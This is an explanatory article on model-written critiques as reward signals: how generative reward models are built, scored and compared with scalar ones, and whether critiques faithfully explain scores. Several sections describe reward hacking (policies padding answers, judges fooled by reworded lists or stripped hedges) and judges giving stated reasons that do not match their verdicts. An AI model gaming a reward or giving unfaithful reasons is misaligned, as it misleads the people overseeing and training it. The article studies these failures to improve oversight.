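# Model-written critiques as reward signals, and whether they can replace human annotation

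## What does a written critique add to a reward signal?

In critique-based reward modelling, a second model writes out the faults and merits of a language model's output before scoring it. The written assessment is the critique, and the score is the reward used to train the language model. Older reward models return only the score. Developers who also ask for a critique have three separate hopes: that people can examine the reward, that it is harder to cheat, and that it needs fewer human labels.

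### How a model learns from comparisons

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, which makes it fluent but does not make it follow instructions. Reinforcement learning is one way to address this. The model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs, each output receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The hard part is scoring the outputs, because a simple program can check the answer to a sum but cannot judge which of two condolence letters a bereaved person would prefer.

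Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people to compare behaviour instead of scoring it. People chose the better of two short stretches of behaviour, and a model learned a reward from their choices. Feedback on less than 1% of the policies' interactions was enough to train them.

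In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, a general-purpose language model. They hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then rank four to nine outputs for the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs.

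From such pairs they trained a scalar reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number. Training pushes the number for the preferred response above the number for the other, according to the rule

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this rule gives to the human choice. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 1 means that labellers should pick A about 73% of the time. Only the gap enters the formula. Adding 100 to every reward would change nothing, and Ouyang and colleagues had to fix the zero point by convention. A single reward therefore means little by itself. Nor does it keep any trace of why the labellers chose as they did, or of how far they differed, and they differed a good deal: the contractors agreed with each other 72.6%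 of the time.

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested how many of them a developer can do without. They wrote roughly ten principles in plain language, showed a model two responses to a harmful prompt, and asked it which response was better according to one of the principles. A model that gives a verdict or score on an output is called a judge. The judge's choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, and the researchers trained a preference model on these choices together with human labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels of harm. People still wrote the principles, supplied the helpfulness labels and compared the finished assistants.

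### Reward hacking

A reward model approximates human judgement, and training a policy to maximise its score can lead to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without the improvement it was meant to measure. Suppose that labellers tended to choose longer answers because longer answers tended to be better. The reward model then treats length as a sign of quality. Padding an answer is easier than getting it right, so the policy learns to pad, and the reward rises without the answers getting any better.

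Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, connect reward hacking with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their definition is somewhat stricter, since it requires that what the developers really want gets worse as the reward rises. They find that every current source of reward can be hacked. Human labels reduce many considerations to one number, AI labels carry over the blind spots of the model that gave them, and a program that checks final answers doesn't check how the policy reached them.

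Scalar reward models can be exploited in practice. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight openly available ones on pairs of responses, one good and the other built to exploit the reward. On average, the models scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On one kind of manipulation, hedge stripping, one model did so in only 21.4% of pairs. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of manipulation.

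### From scores to changes in the policy

How much damage a bad score does depends on the algorithm that uses it. A common one is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, needs an additional model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops that model. The policy answers the same question several times (64 times in *DeepSeekMath*), a reward model or a checking program scores every answer, and the group's average serves as the expectation. The advantage of output *i*, which decides whether training makes that output more or less likely, is

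$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the output's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward in its group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Take a right-or-wrong reward like the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), and a group of four answers of which one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Now let the judge accept one of the wrong answers by mistake. The mean and the standard deviation both become 0.5, the accepted wrong answer jumps from −0.58 to +1, and the correct answer falls from +1.73 to +1. Training now reinforces the right answer and the wrong one equally.

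The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that an output's advantage depends only on how it compares with the others in its group. If a judge overrates every output by the same amount, it does no harm, because subtracting the mean removes the excess. The harm comes from ranking the outputs in the wrong order.

### One answer, with and without a critique

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) includes several complete judgements, one of which can be checked with only school algebra. The problem is to find the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal (x = 2/x − 1). The correct answer is −2, but one response got a sign wrong in the quadratic formula and gave −1.

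As a bare number, the judgement on that response is −0.0149. A reader can set it beside the 0.0027 that the correct response received and see that the order is right. There is nothing else to look at. With the critique, the same −0.0149 comes at the end of several paragraphs of assessment. Two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, judged both responses:

| Judge | Answer given | Score | What the critique has on the answer |
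|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | −2 (right) | 0.0027 | a clear step-by-step solution |
| 8B | −1 (wrong) | −0.0149 | "the only valid solution" |
| 70B | −2 (right) | 0.0193 | correct |
| 70B | −1 (wrong) | 0.0046 | correct |

Most of the 8B critique of the wrong answer is advice on presentation, such as explaining the quadratic formula to readers who do not know it. It also recommends substituting the answer into the original equation. Doing so gives 2/(−1) − 1 = −3, which is not −1. The critique is therefore wrong on the one point that matters, whether the answer is correct, and a reader can find this out without knowing anything about the model. The critique also shows that the judge attends a great deal to tone and completeness and very little to arithmetic, which no number of bare scores would reveal as quickly.

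The written critique does not explain the score. Both models scored the wrong answer below the right one even though their critiques endorsed the wrong answer, so something other than the stated reasons must have helped to lower its score. The margin was also tiny. If the printed scores are on the same scale as the training rule, the 8B model's gap of 0.0176 means a 50.4% chance that the right answer is better. GRPO would hide how small this gap is. In a group of only these two responses, dividing by the standard deviation turns the scores into advantages of +1 and −1, as it would for a gap a thousand times as large.

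### Where written judgements came from

*Constitutional AI* first used critiques to produce training data, rather than as part of the reward. Bai and colleagues had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful responses, then trained it on the rewritten versions. In a later stage, a judge compared responses, and larger models made noticeably better choices when they reasoned in writing first. Bai and colleagues also warned that handing supervision to models automates decisions and may well obscure them, so they used written reasoning to keep the decisions legible.

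*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) studied judges that had received no special training for the role. Its standard prompts asked for a short explanation followed by a verdict or rating. On 80 two-part questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of the cases where neither declared a tie, while the experts agreed with each other in 81%. With ties counted, the figures for the first part of each question were 66% and 63%, which suggests that such preferences are less settled than the higher figures imply. The study used these judges to evaluate chatbots. Ankner and colleagues noted a year later that such judges generally predicted human preferences less well than scalar reward models did.

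Reward models from 2024 combined the two lines of work by producing a critique and then a score that depends on it. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) took the critiques from a separate model, while Ankner and colleagues used one model to write the critique and give the score. Ankner and colleagues' method raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test set of nearly 3,000 preference pairs, by 4.65 percentage points for the 8B model and 5.84 for the 70B model. But when Ye and colleagues started from a model that already had instruction and preference training, the version without critiques was the most accurate on four of five test sets. Later designs often drop the separate score and have the judge write its score or choice as text. A judge trained to write a critique and then a verdict that serves as the reward is called a generative reward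 model. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists "3 out of 5" for a single response and "Response 1 is better than Response 2" for a pair as typical verdicts.

### Three claims

The most modest claim for these models is that people can inspect the reasons behind their rewards. Zheng and colleagues listed explainability as one of two main benefits of using a model as a judge, and *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) credits reasoning before the reward with "more transparent supervision". The claim has some merit. Bai and colleagues observed that even published preference labels reveal little about the aims of training, because nobody can take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of them. But critiques can also become too numerous to read. *DeepSeekMath* trained on about 144,000 questions with 64 outputs each, and a judge that wrote a critique of every output would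 produce about 9.2 million critiques in a single pass. At that scale, people would have to read a sample or have another model read the critiques for them.

A bolder claim is that a reward with reasons is harder to hack. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from ByteDance, compares a verifier that gives its verdict directly with one that reasons at length first. It claims that the detailed reasoning makes loopholes harder to exploit. On the harder of two tests, the direct verifier scored 82.7% and the reasoning verifier 99.3%. But these scores measure accuracy on a fixed set of answers, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones, and whatever the verifier wrongly accepts becomes more frequent.

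The claim that matters most in practice is that judges of this kind can replace human annotators. Ye and colleagues estimated that one good model-written critique is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs, but they attached the critiques to pairs that people had labelled. A judge's agreement with people on chat questions is also a weak guide to how well it judges other work. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials on mathematics questions, and in 3 of 20 when it first solved the problem separately and then saw its own solution as a reference.

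Each of these claims could be true while the others are false. A judge can write readable explanations and still be easy to fool. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword every item without adding information, and placed the reworded items before the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. In one molecular biology example, GPT-3.5 explained that the padded answer was more comprehensive, partly because of the rephrased definitions. Any reader would catch this mistake, but a policy in training would still have received the reward.

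A judge can resist hacking without giving true reasons. In the algebra example, both judges ranked the answers correctly even though their critiques contained a plain falsehood. Writing at length may improve a judge's verdicts by giving it more computation, even if the text remains a poor guide to those verdicts.

A model can replace annotators without giving reasons or being hard to exploit. The preference model in *Constitutional AI* returned only a number, yet it did the job of the people who would have labelled harm. Annotators can be exploited too. In earlier work by the same group, crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, and the assistant became evasive. A model that reproduced those labels exactly would have fully replaced the crowdworkers and had the same fault. Even if a judge gave sound reasons and withstood every known trick, its developers might still need people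 to tell them whether it was applying the right standard.

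## How is a critique produced and turned into a reward?

GRPO and similar algorithms need one number for each response, but a critique is text. A developer therefore has to decide how the judge learns to write critiques and how to turn them into numbers. Both choices affect how much of the process between response and reward a person can read.

### Prompted judges

In the simplest design, which Zheng and colleagues studied, an existing language model writes an assessment and then a score, without further training. A short program extracts the score from the text. The score can depend on the critique only if the critique comes first, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it.

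A reader can see everything such a judge writes, including the score. But the model has not been trained to judge or corrected when it judges badly. The other designs all add some training or correction of this kind.

### A critique followed by a scoring layer

Ankner and colleagues' Critique-out-Loud (CLoud) models generate the critique as text but compute the score separately. A language model's final layer turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token. CLoud uses that layer to write the critique and adds a small second layer, the reward head, which turns the model's state after the prompt, response and critique into a numerical score.

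Training takes three steps. Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model, writes critiques of both responses in each preference pair, and CLoud learns to imitate them. CLoud then writes its own critiques of the same responses, which take the place of the larger model's. Finally, it trains on the new data to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+, c^+) - r(x, y^-, c^-)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}}$$

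Here $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected responses to prompt $x$, and $c^+$ and $c^-$ are their critiques. The function σ turns the gap between two rewards into a probability, as in the rule for scalar reward models. The last term, weighted by λ, maintains the model's ability to write critiques.

Skipping the middle step lowered average accuracy by 5.60 percentage points for the 8B model, more than the 4.65 points that critiques had added. The 70B model lost 3.03 points. The reward head has to be trained on critiques of the same quality as those it will receive in use. Llama-3.1-405B also decided which response in each pair was better, so no person labelled these pairs.

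A developer whose model is the strongest available has no larger model to learn from. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025; first released in November 2024) describes Critic-RM, a method for this case. The model writes ten critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10. A pair of responses stays in the training data only if the preferred response has the higher average score. The same model then either ranks the surviving critiques and keeps the best two or condenses them into summaries. During the first pass over the data, the model trains only on writing critiques. During the second pass, the weight on critiques falls from 1 to 0.1 as the weight on predicting the reward rises.

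People provided most of the preference labels in Critic-RM. The rest came from synthetic data for subjects such as mathematics, where a solution counted as preferred if its answer was correct. Critic-RM filters critiques by checking only their scores against these labels, so a critique that contains a false statement can still pass.

*MM-RLHF* (2025), which deals with models that handle images as well as text, bases its critiques on the reasons human annotators gave for their scores. These notes were too brief to improve the reward model much, so the developers trained it on expanded versions.

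In all three designs, people can read the critique but not the last step, which turns it into a reward. The reward head can give a low score after a favourable critique, as it did in the algebra example.

### The probability of "Yes"

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, do without the extra layer. Their verifier reads a problem and a proposed solution, reasons through the solution in writing, and then answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". The reward is the probability that the model gives to "Yes" at that point. Different attempts at the reasoning can lead to different answers, so the verifier writes K critiques and averages:

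$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, c_k)$$

In most of their experiments K is 32.

The verifier learns from model-written critiques of solutions known to be right or wrong. Asking a model for critiques and keeping those with the correct verdict produced poor training data, because a guess between yes and no is right half the time, so flawed critiques can pass the filter. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the critique-writing model, but not the verifier, a correct solution for reference, which made errors easier to find. They then filtered the critiques by verdict.

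In one grade-school problem, a man replaces cable television with streaming services, two of which cost $10 *each*, less 20%. The solution overlooked "each". A verifier without written reasoning gave it 0.999 out of 1. One that reasoned in writing recomputed the price of the bundle, found the mistake, and gave the solution 0.0015. On a harder problem about the equation of a line, a sample critique also found the error, but the average score over all critiques was 0.438, so many of the others must have leaned towards "Yes". Someone who read only the sample would have seen a clear rejection and not known that the solution came close to passing.

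### Judges that write out their criteria

More recent judges often state their criteria before they evaluate a response. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes this as a trend in generative reward models (GRMs) and notes that the criteria may come from people, another model or the judge itself.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model developed at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It reads a prompt with one or more responses, writes its own principles suited to judging them, writes a critique based on those principles, and gives each response a score from 1 to 10. The principles only help if they are good. In a preliminary test on difficult chat questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with principles it had written itself, and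 77.8% with only those principles that had led to correct verdicts. DeepSeek-GRM therefore learns to write principles and critiques together, first by imitating sampled judgements that matched the labels and then by reinforcement learning.

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to compare two responses. For mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, the judge solves the problem itself and checks both responses against its solution. For chat, it writes a rubric, gives each criterion a weight, justifies the weights, and compares the responses using quotations or summaries from each. In both cases, it then names the winner. Before reinforcement learning, the judge was trained to imitate arguments for the preferred response, written by stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3, that had been told which response was preferred. Liu and colleagues also revealed the label when generating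 some of DeepSeek-GRM's training data, and found that the resulting critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks.

A person or another model supplies R3's rubric, and R3 returns an explanation with a score from 1 to 5, a choice between two responses, or a true-or-false verdict. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained the model by imitation alone. They had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 explain its judgement of 20,000 examples, then discarded explanations whose score disagreed with the label, which left about 14,000. For a smaller training set, they also removed examples that a small model always got right, which left about 4,000.

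| Judge | What it learns from | What a person can read | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | no extra training | critique and score | the text |
| CLoud | a larger model's critiques and labels | critique | a reward head |
| Critic-RM | its own critiques, filtered by preference labels | critique | a reward head |
| Generative verifier | model-written critiques of solutions known to be right or wrong | reasoning and a yes or no | the probability of "Yes", averaged over critiques |
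| DeepSeek-GRM | its own judgements that match labels, then reinforcement learning | principles, critique and scores | the text |
| RM-R1 | stronger models' arguments for the label, then reinforcement learning | weighted rubric or own solution, comparison and verdict | the text |
| R3 | DeepSeek-R1's explanations that match labels | supplied rubric, explanation and score | the text |

### Formulas for the reward

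When a judge writes a score, the program can simply use it. But whole numbers from 1 to 10 often tie, and a group in which every response gets a 7 has no differences for GRPO to learn from. The program can instead look at the probabilities the model gave to all the possible scores and take the expected score,

$$r = \sum_x x\,p(x)$$

If the judge puts a probability of 0.5 on 7, 0.3 on 8 and 0.2 on 5, the reward is the probability-weighted average, 6.9. Another response with a written score of 7 will usually have slightly different probabilities and so a different reward. The generative verifier's reward uses the same formula with only two scores, 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". When Liu and colleagues combined eight judgements from a prompted-style judge, using the probabilities as weights raised its overall accuracy slightly, from 67.6% to 68.1%. For DeepSeek-GRM, they add up the written scores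 from several critiques. With 32 critiques, the total can range from 32 to 320, which makes ties much rarer.

RM-R1 and other pairwise judges only choose between two responses, so a single response has no score. A developer can compare every response in a group with every other and use its average win rate:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} P(i \text{ beats } j)$$

where G is the size of the group. A response that beats two of three rivals gets 0.67.

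With a rubric, the judge gives a verdict $v_k$ on each criterion, such as 1 for satisfied and 0 for not, and a program combines them using weights $w_k$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) uses a similar formula to reward a model's reasoning. It adds up the scores of the satisfied criteria and rescales the sum so that the lowest possible total becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

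A weighted sum allows good style to make up for a broken instruction if the style criteria carry enough weight. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, rule this out in their judge, ReVeR. They separate hard rules, which a response either meets or breaks, from principles, which get 0 to 100 points each:

$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

Here $h$ is the number of hard rules that the response meets, and $\bar{p}$ is its average number of points across the principles. The second term is always below 1, so a response that meets three hard rules and does terribly on every principle scores higher (3) than one that meets two and does perfectly on every principle (2.99).

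In ReVeR, a program computes the reward from the verdicts, so anyone with the verdicts can reproduce it exactly. In RM-R1, the judge also writes weights, but no program uses them. The judge chooses the winner itself, and a reader can only check whether the weights and comparisons favor that response.

### From four critiques to four advantages

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue and wants an answer in under 80 words that a child can follow. The judge's rubric gives 5 points for a correct explanation, 3 for keeping to the length and 2 for simple wording. The policy writes four responses, and the judge assesses each one:

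| Response | Critique in brief | Points | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right about scattered light, 62 words, simple | 5 + 3 + 2 | 1.0 | +1.37 |
| B | right and simple, but 130 words | 5 + 0 + 2 | 0.7 | +0.34 |
| C | wrong (the sky reflects the sea), 55 words, simple | 0 + 3 + 2 | 0.5 | −0.34 |
| D | wrong in the same way, 120 words, simple | 0 + 0 + 2 | 0.2 | −1.37 |

The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.29. Response A's reward is 0.4 above the mean, and dividing that by the standard deviation gives an advantage of +1.37. Training makes A much more likely, B slightly more likely, and C and D less likely.

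In this kind of training, a critique can improve the number used to update the policy, but the policy doesn't receive the critique itself. Although the judge found that B was too long, the policy receives only +0.34, and GRPO applies that number to the whole response, including the excess words. The policy can learn to be brief only because shorter responses tend to do better across many groups.

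A mistaken critique of one response can turn another response's advantage negative. If the critique wrongly marks the story about the sea in response C as correct, C scores 1.0. The mean score rises to 0.725 and B's advantage drops from +0.34 to −0.08, so training slightly discourages B's correct explanation.

A pairwise judge that ranked the four responses in the same order would give win rates of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These are close to the figures from the rubric. But any ranking of four responses without ties gives these numbers, however small the differences in quality.

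### Reinforcement learning for the judge

DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 themselves train with GRPO. The judge takes the place of the policy, and its critiques and verdicts are the outputs to reward. Both use essentially the same rule:

$$R = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the verdict matches the label} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A critique earns a reward when its verdict matches the label. For Chen and colleagues, this means that RM-R1 names the preferred response. For Liu and colleagues, it means that the model gives the best response the highest score or, when there is only one response, gives it a score equal to the label. This is called outcome supervision because the reward depends only on the verdict. A large part of its appeal is that any set of labelled responses can supply the reward.

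The reward depends only on whether the judge's verdict matches the label. For example, a judge might write four critiques of a pair in which the label favours response A. One finds a real error in B and chooses A, another chooses A for its neat formatting, and the other two choose B. The rewards are +1, +1, −1 and −1, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the advantages equal the rewards. Training therefore reinforces the critique about formatting as much as the one that found the error. Over many pairs, finding errors should lead to correct verdicts more often than judging by formatting does, and to that extent the rule favours better critiques. But it rewards two habits equally if they lead to the right verdict equally often, so a judge can give flawed reasons for correct verdicts.

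This practice exists because preference data come with labels for the verdict but hardly ever for the reasons. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), in which one model solves a problem and criticises each step as it goes, has no correct critiques of the steps to compare with. It therefore rewards the critic for being right about the final answer and relies on that to improve the critiques of the steps.

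The critiques stay well formatted mostly because of the model that training starts from. Chen and colleagues tried adding a reward for following the required format and saw no significant difference, since RM-R1 had already learned the format by imitation. Liu and colleagues didn't use a format reward either, and relied instead on a stronger penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

Liu and Wang measured directly how outcome supervision affects the written part of a judgement. In ReVeR, one model writes a rubric from the user's request alone, and another applies it. They trained the rubric writer by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when its rubric led to a higher score for the preferred response and 0 otherwise. Average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but the rubrics matched those that experts had written for the same requests less closely. They measured the match with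 the F1 score, which combines the share of expert criteria that a rubric recovers with the share of its own criteria that match an expert's. F1 fell from 32.1 to 27.0 on chat requests and from 46.3 to 38.1 on requests with specific instructions.

The cause is that the rubric writer gets no reward for a tie. Two responses that meet the same hard rules tie unless a principle separates them, and principles with 100-point scales nearly always do. On requests with specific instructions, the share of hard rules in the rubrics fell from 66.1% to 52.5%, as general qualities such as accuracy replaced explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. The rubric writer was rewarded for telling two responses apart, and a rubric can get better at that while becoming a worse description of what the user asked for.

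### Accuracy compared with scalar models

Yu and colleagues report that Critic-RM improves accuracy on RewardBench by 3.7% to 7.3% over standard reward models and prompted judges. A scalar reward model trained on the same preference data reached 86.4%, while Critic-RM reached 89.6% or 90.5%, depending on the version, a relative improvement of 3.7% or 4.7%. Critic-RM also did 6.2% to 7.3% better than Llama-3.1-405B as a prompted judge. CLoud, which Yu and colleagues retrained on the same data, reached only 87.6%, so the way critiques are made seems to matter at least as much as having them. Critic-RM needed only a tenth of the labelled data to overtake the scalar model.

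In April 2025, Liu and colleagues made an unusually even comparison of reward models. They built every kind from the same 27-billion-parameter model, Gemma-2-27B, and kept the training data as similar as the designs allowed. The overall figure averages four sets of tests, one of which, PPE Correctness, consists of tasks with checkable answers.

| Reward model | Overall | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
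| Judge in the style of Zheng and colleagues | 67.8 | 58.8 |
| Scalar reward model | 68.6 | 66.7 |
| CLoud | 68.7 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one critique | 69.9 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 critiques | 71.0 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 critiques with filter | 72.8 | 63.2 |

With a single critique, the GRM beats the scalar model by 1.3 points, and that lead depends on the GRM always writing its most likely next token. When it sampled tokens at random, as it must to produce varied critiques, one critique gave 67.9%, slightly less than CLoud's 68.5% under the same conditions. The GRM's clear lead comes from combining many critiques, and partly from the filter in the last row, a scalar reward model that estimates whether each judgement is correct and discards the worse half. On tasks with checkable answers, the plain scalar model beat every version of the GRM, which is surprising because written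 reasoning ought to help most there.

RM-R1 shows the opposite pattern. In May 2025 its best version, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for the best scalar model, with 70 billion. Its largest lead was on RM-Bench, the benchmark most dependent on reasoning, where it scored 83.9% and the scalar model scored 70.9%. RM-R1 solves reasoning problems itself before judging the answers, which may explain why its results differ from DeepSeek-GRM's, although the two also differ in their starting models and training data. On RewardBench the scalar model scored higher, at 95.1% compared with 91.4% for the best RM-R1 version on that benchmark.

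By October 2026, small judges had overtaken these. Liu and Wang tested reasoning and rubric-based judges on eleven sets of preference pairs. ReVeR, which uses 4-billion-parameter models and can run short programs to count words or letters, averaged 69.1%, while the best 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 averaged 65.6%. The larger model was still better on ordinary chat. The comparison includes no scalar models, so it shows progress among GRMs but not how far they now lead scalar models.

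A judge's accuracy on preference pairs also does not reliably predict how its reward will affect training. Liu and Wang trained the same policy with several of these judges under GRPO. Rubric-RM-8B, which was 63.9% accurate, raised the policy's average test score from 53.9 to 55.1. Rubric-ARM-8B was more accurate, at 66.3%, but lowered the score from 53.9 to 51.8. ReVeR raised it to 57.4.

### The cost of writing critiques

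A scalar reward model needs only one pass over the prompt and response. A judge needs a further pass for every token it writes, and these passes must run in sequence. A 500-token critique therefore adds about 500 steps, although each takes far less computation than reading the whole response. Yu and colleagues list the longer running time among Critic-RM's limitations.

The most accurate designs multiply the amount of computation. With 32 critiques for each output, *DeepSeekMath* would need about 295 million critiques instead of 9.2 million. Pairwise judges also require a lot of computation, because the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the group size. Four responses need 6 comparisons and 64 need 2,016. At 64 responses per question, *DeepSeekMath* would need about 290 million comparisons.

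How much the extra critiques help depends on the judge. For CLoud, averaging over up to 16 critiques improved accuracy only on reasoning tasks, by at most 0.70 percentage points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B. The 8B model improved consistently only on problems with one or two steps, and it got worse on longer ones after eight critiques. Liu and colleagues also saw little gain for CLoud, and observed that its reward head gave similar scores even when the critique changed a lot. DeepSeek-GRM gained more, rising from 67.9% to 72.0% with eight critiques and the filter, though using 32 added only another 0.8 points.

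Running a small judge many times can be cheaper than using a bigger one. On RewardBench, the 27B DeepSeek-GRM writing 32 critiques did about as well as a 671B version writing one. Longer reasoning did not make up for a lack of training as a judge. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length but had no such special training, did worse on a sample of 300 questions than a 236B model trained by imitation to judge.

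### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek has since used a GRM to train its flagship DeepSeek-V4 series, whose larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters. According to the company's report, it used GRPO to train separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then merged them into one. A rule or a test program supplies the reward when it can check the output. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek (2026) states that it dropped scalar reward models and instead uses a GRM with rubric-guided training data.

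The policy also serves as the GRM, so the same network writes the responses and judges them, and reinforcement learning improves it in both roles. DeepSeek argues that the judge benefits from everything the policy has learned about reasoning, which makes its scores "highly robust", and that the method needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". People are still involved, but much less than in collecting preference pairs for a scalar model. DeepSeek doesn't report the number of annotations, the judge's accuracy or a comparison with the scalar models it replaced. The report is good evidence that a leading developer found the approach usable at full scale, but weak evidence of how well the judge performs. The judge may also make the same mistakes as the policy, since they share weights.

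Liu and Wang provide some outside evidence. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller model in the series, as the teacher for ReVeR. It wrote its own rubrics, judged with the help of programs, and averaged 71.7% on their eleven sets of tests, more than any of the specialised judges achieved with a single judgement. But when it judged 41,388 preference pairs to produce training data, its preference contradicted the label in about a fifth of them. Some of those labels may be wrong, but the model's scores alone are not enough to identify them.

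## Does the critique show why the score was given?

A critique can describe a response well without showing why the judge gave the response its score. In the algebra example, both judges gave the wrong answer a lower score after writing critiques that called it correct, so a reader could not have told from the critiques alone which answer would score higher. Researchers have since measured how often a judge's reasons don't match its verdict. Their tests do not all measure the same thing, so a critique can pass one and fail another.

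### Four properties of a critique

A critique is readable if a person can follow it, and true if the response has the faults and merits it lists. It matches human reasons if it contains the points people gave for their own verdict on the same response. It is faithful if its reasons are the ones that produced the judge's verdict.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a judge chose the right response but gave a different reason from the human annotator's. The prompt asks for the main causes of the French Revolution. Response A lists economic crisis, social inequality, Enlightenment ideas and the cost of helping the Americans in their own revolution. Response B mainly blames a weak king. The judge chose A, writing that both responses were factually correct but that A had the better structure, whereas the human annotator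 objected that B got the history wrong.

| Property | The judge's critique |
|---|---|
| Readable | yes |
| True | only in part: A does list several causes, but B is not factually correct |
| Matches human reasons | no |
| Faithful | unknown |

The last entry is "unknown" because two different judges could have written this text. One misses the historical errors and chooses A for its structure, so its critique is faithful even though its knowledge of history is poor. The other detects the errors and chooses A because of them, but writes about structure because critiques often do. A person can check whether a critique is true by reading the response, and whether it matches human reasons by reading the annotator's notes, but testing whether it is faithful requires changing the input or the critique and seeing how the verdict responds.

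### Two possible verdicts

A judge that compares two responses can only answer A or B, so it is often right by luck. Suppose that it finds the real difference in a share $q$ of all pairs and guesses in the rest, and that a guess is right with probability $g$. Then the share of its correct verdicts that rest on a guess is

$$\frac{(1-q)\,g}{q+(1-q)\,g}$$

If $q$ and $g$ are both 0.5, the judge is right about 75% of pairs, and a third of those correct verdicts are lucky guesses. If a mathematics problem has 1,000 possible answers, a guess is right once in a thousand times, and with the same $q$ the lucky share falls to 0.1%. Unlike a correct choice between two responses, a correct final number is therefore good evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound.

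Real judges can do better than a coin toss because length, neatness and tone correlate somewhat with quality. But relying on these shortcuts makes the problem worse. If they raise $g$ to 0.7, the judge's accuracy rises to 85%, and the share of correct verdicts without a good reason behind them rises to 41%.

Developers who train models on mathematics also face this problem with multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and they usually drop such questions or rewrite them so that the model has to fill in the answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that judges can't avoid the problem this way, because their task is to compare two responses. This slightly overstates the case, since DeepSeek-GRM can score several responses at once, and a judge guessing the best of four would be right only a quarter of the time. But preference data mostly come in pairs, and the label on a pair only records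 which response is better.

Researchers tested the argument by comparing models' answers with their reasoning on two kinds of task. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, every model reached almost all of its correct answers through valid reasoning. On HelpSteer3, a set of preference pairs with reasons written by human experts, flawed critiques accompanied 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44.2% of the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1's. Of these three, only RM-R1 was trained specifically to judge, and its developers rewarded it only for matching the label.

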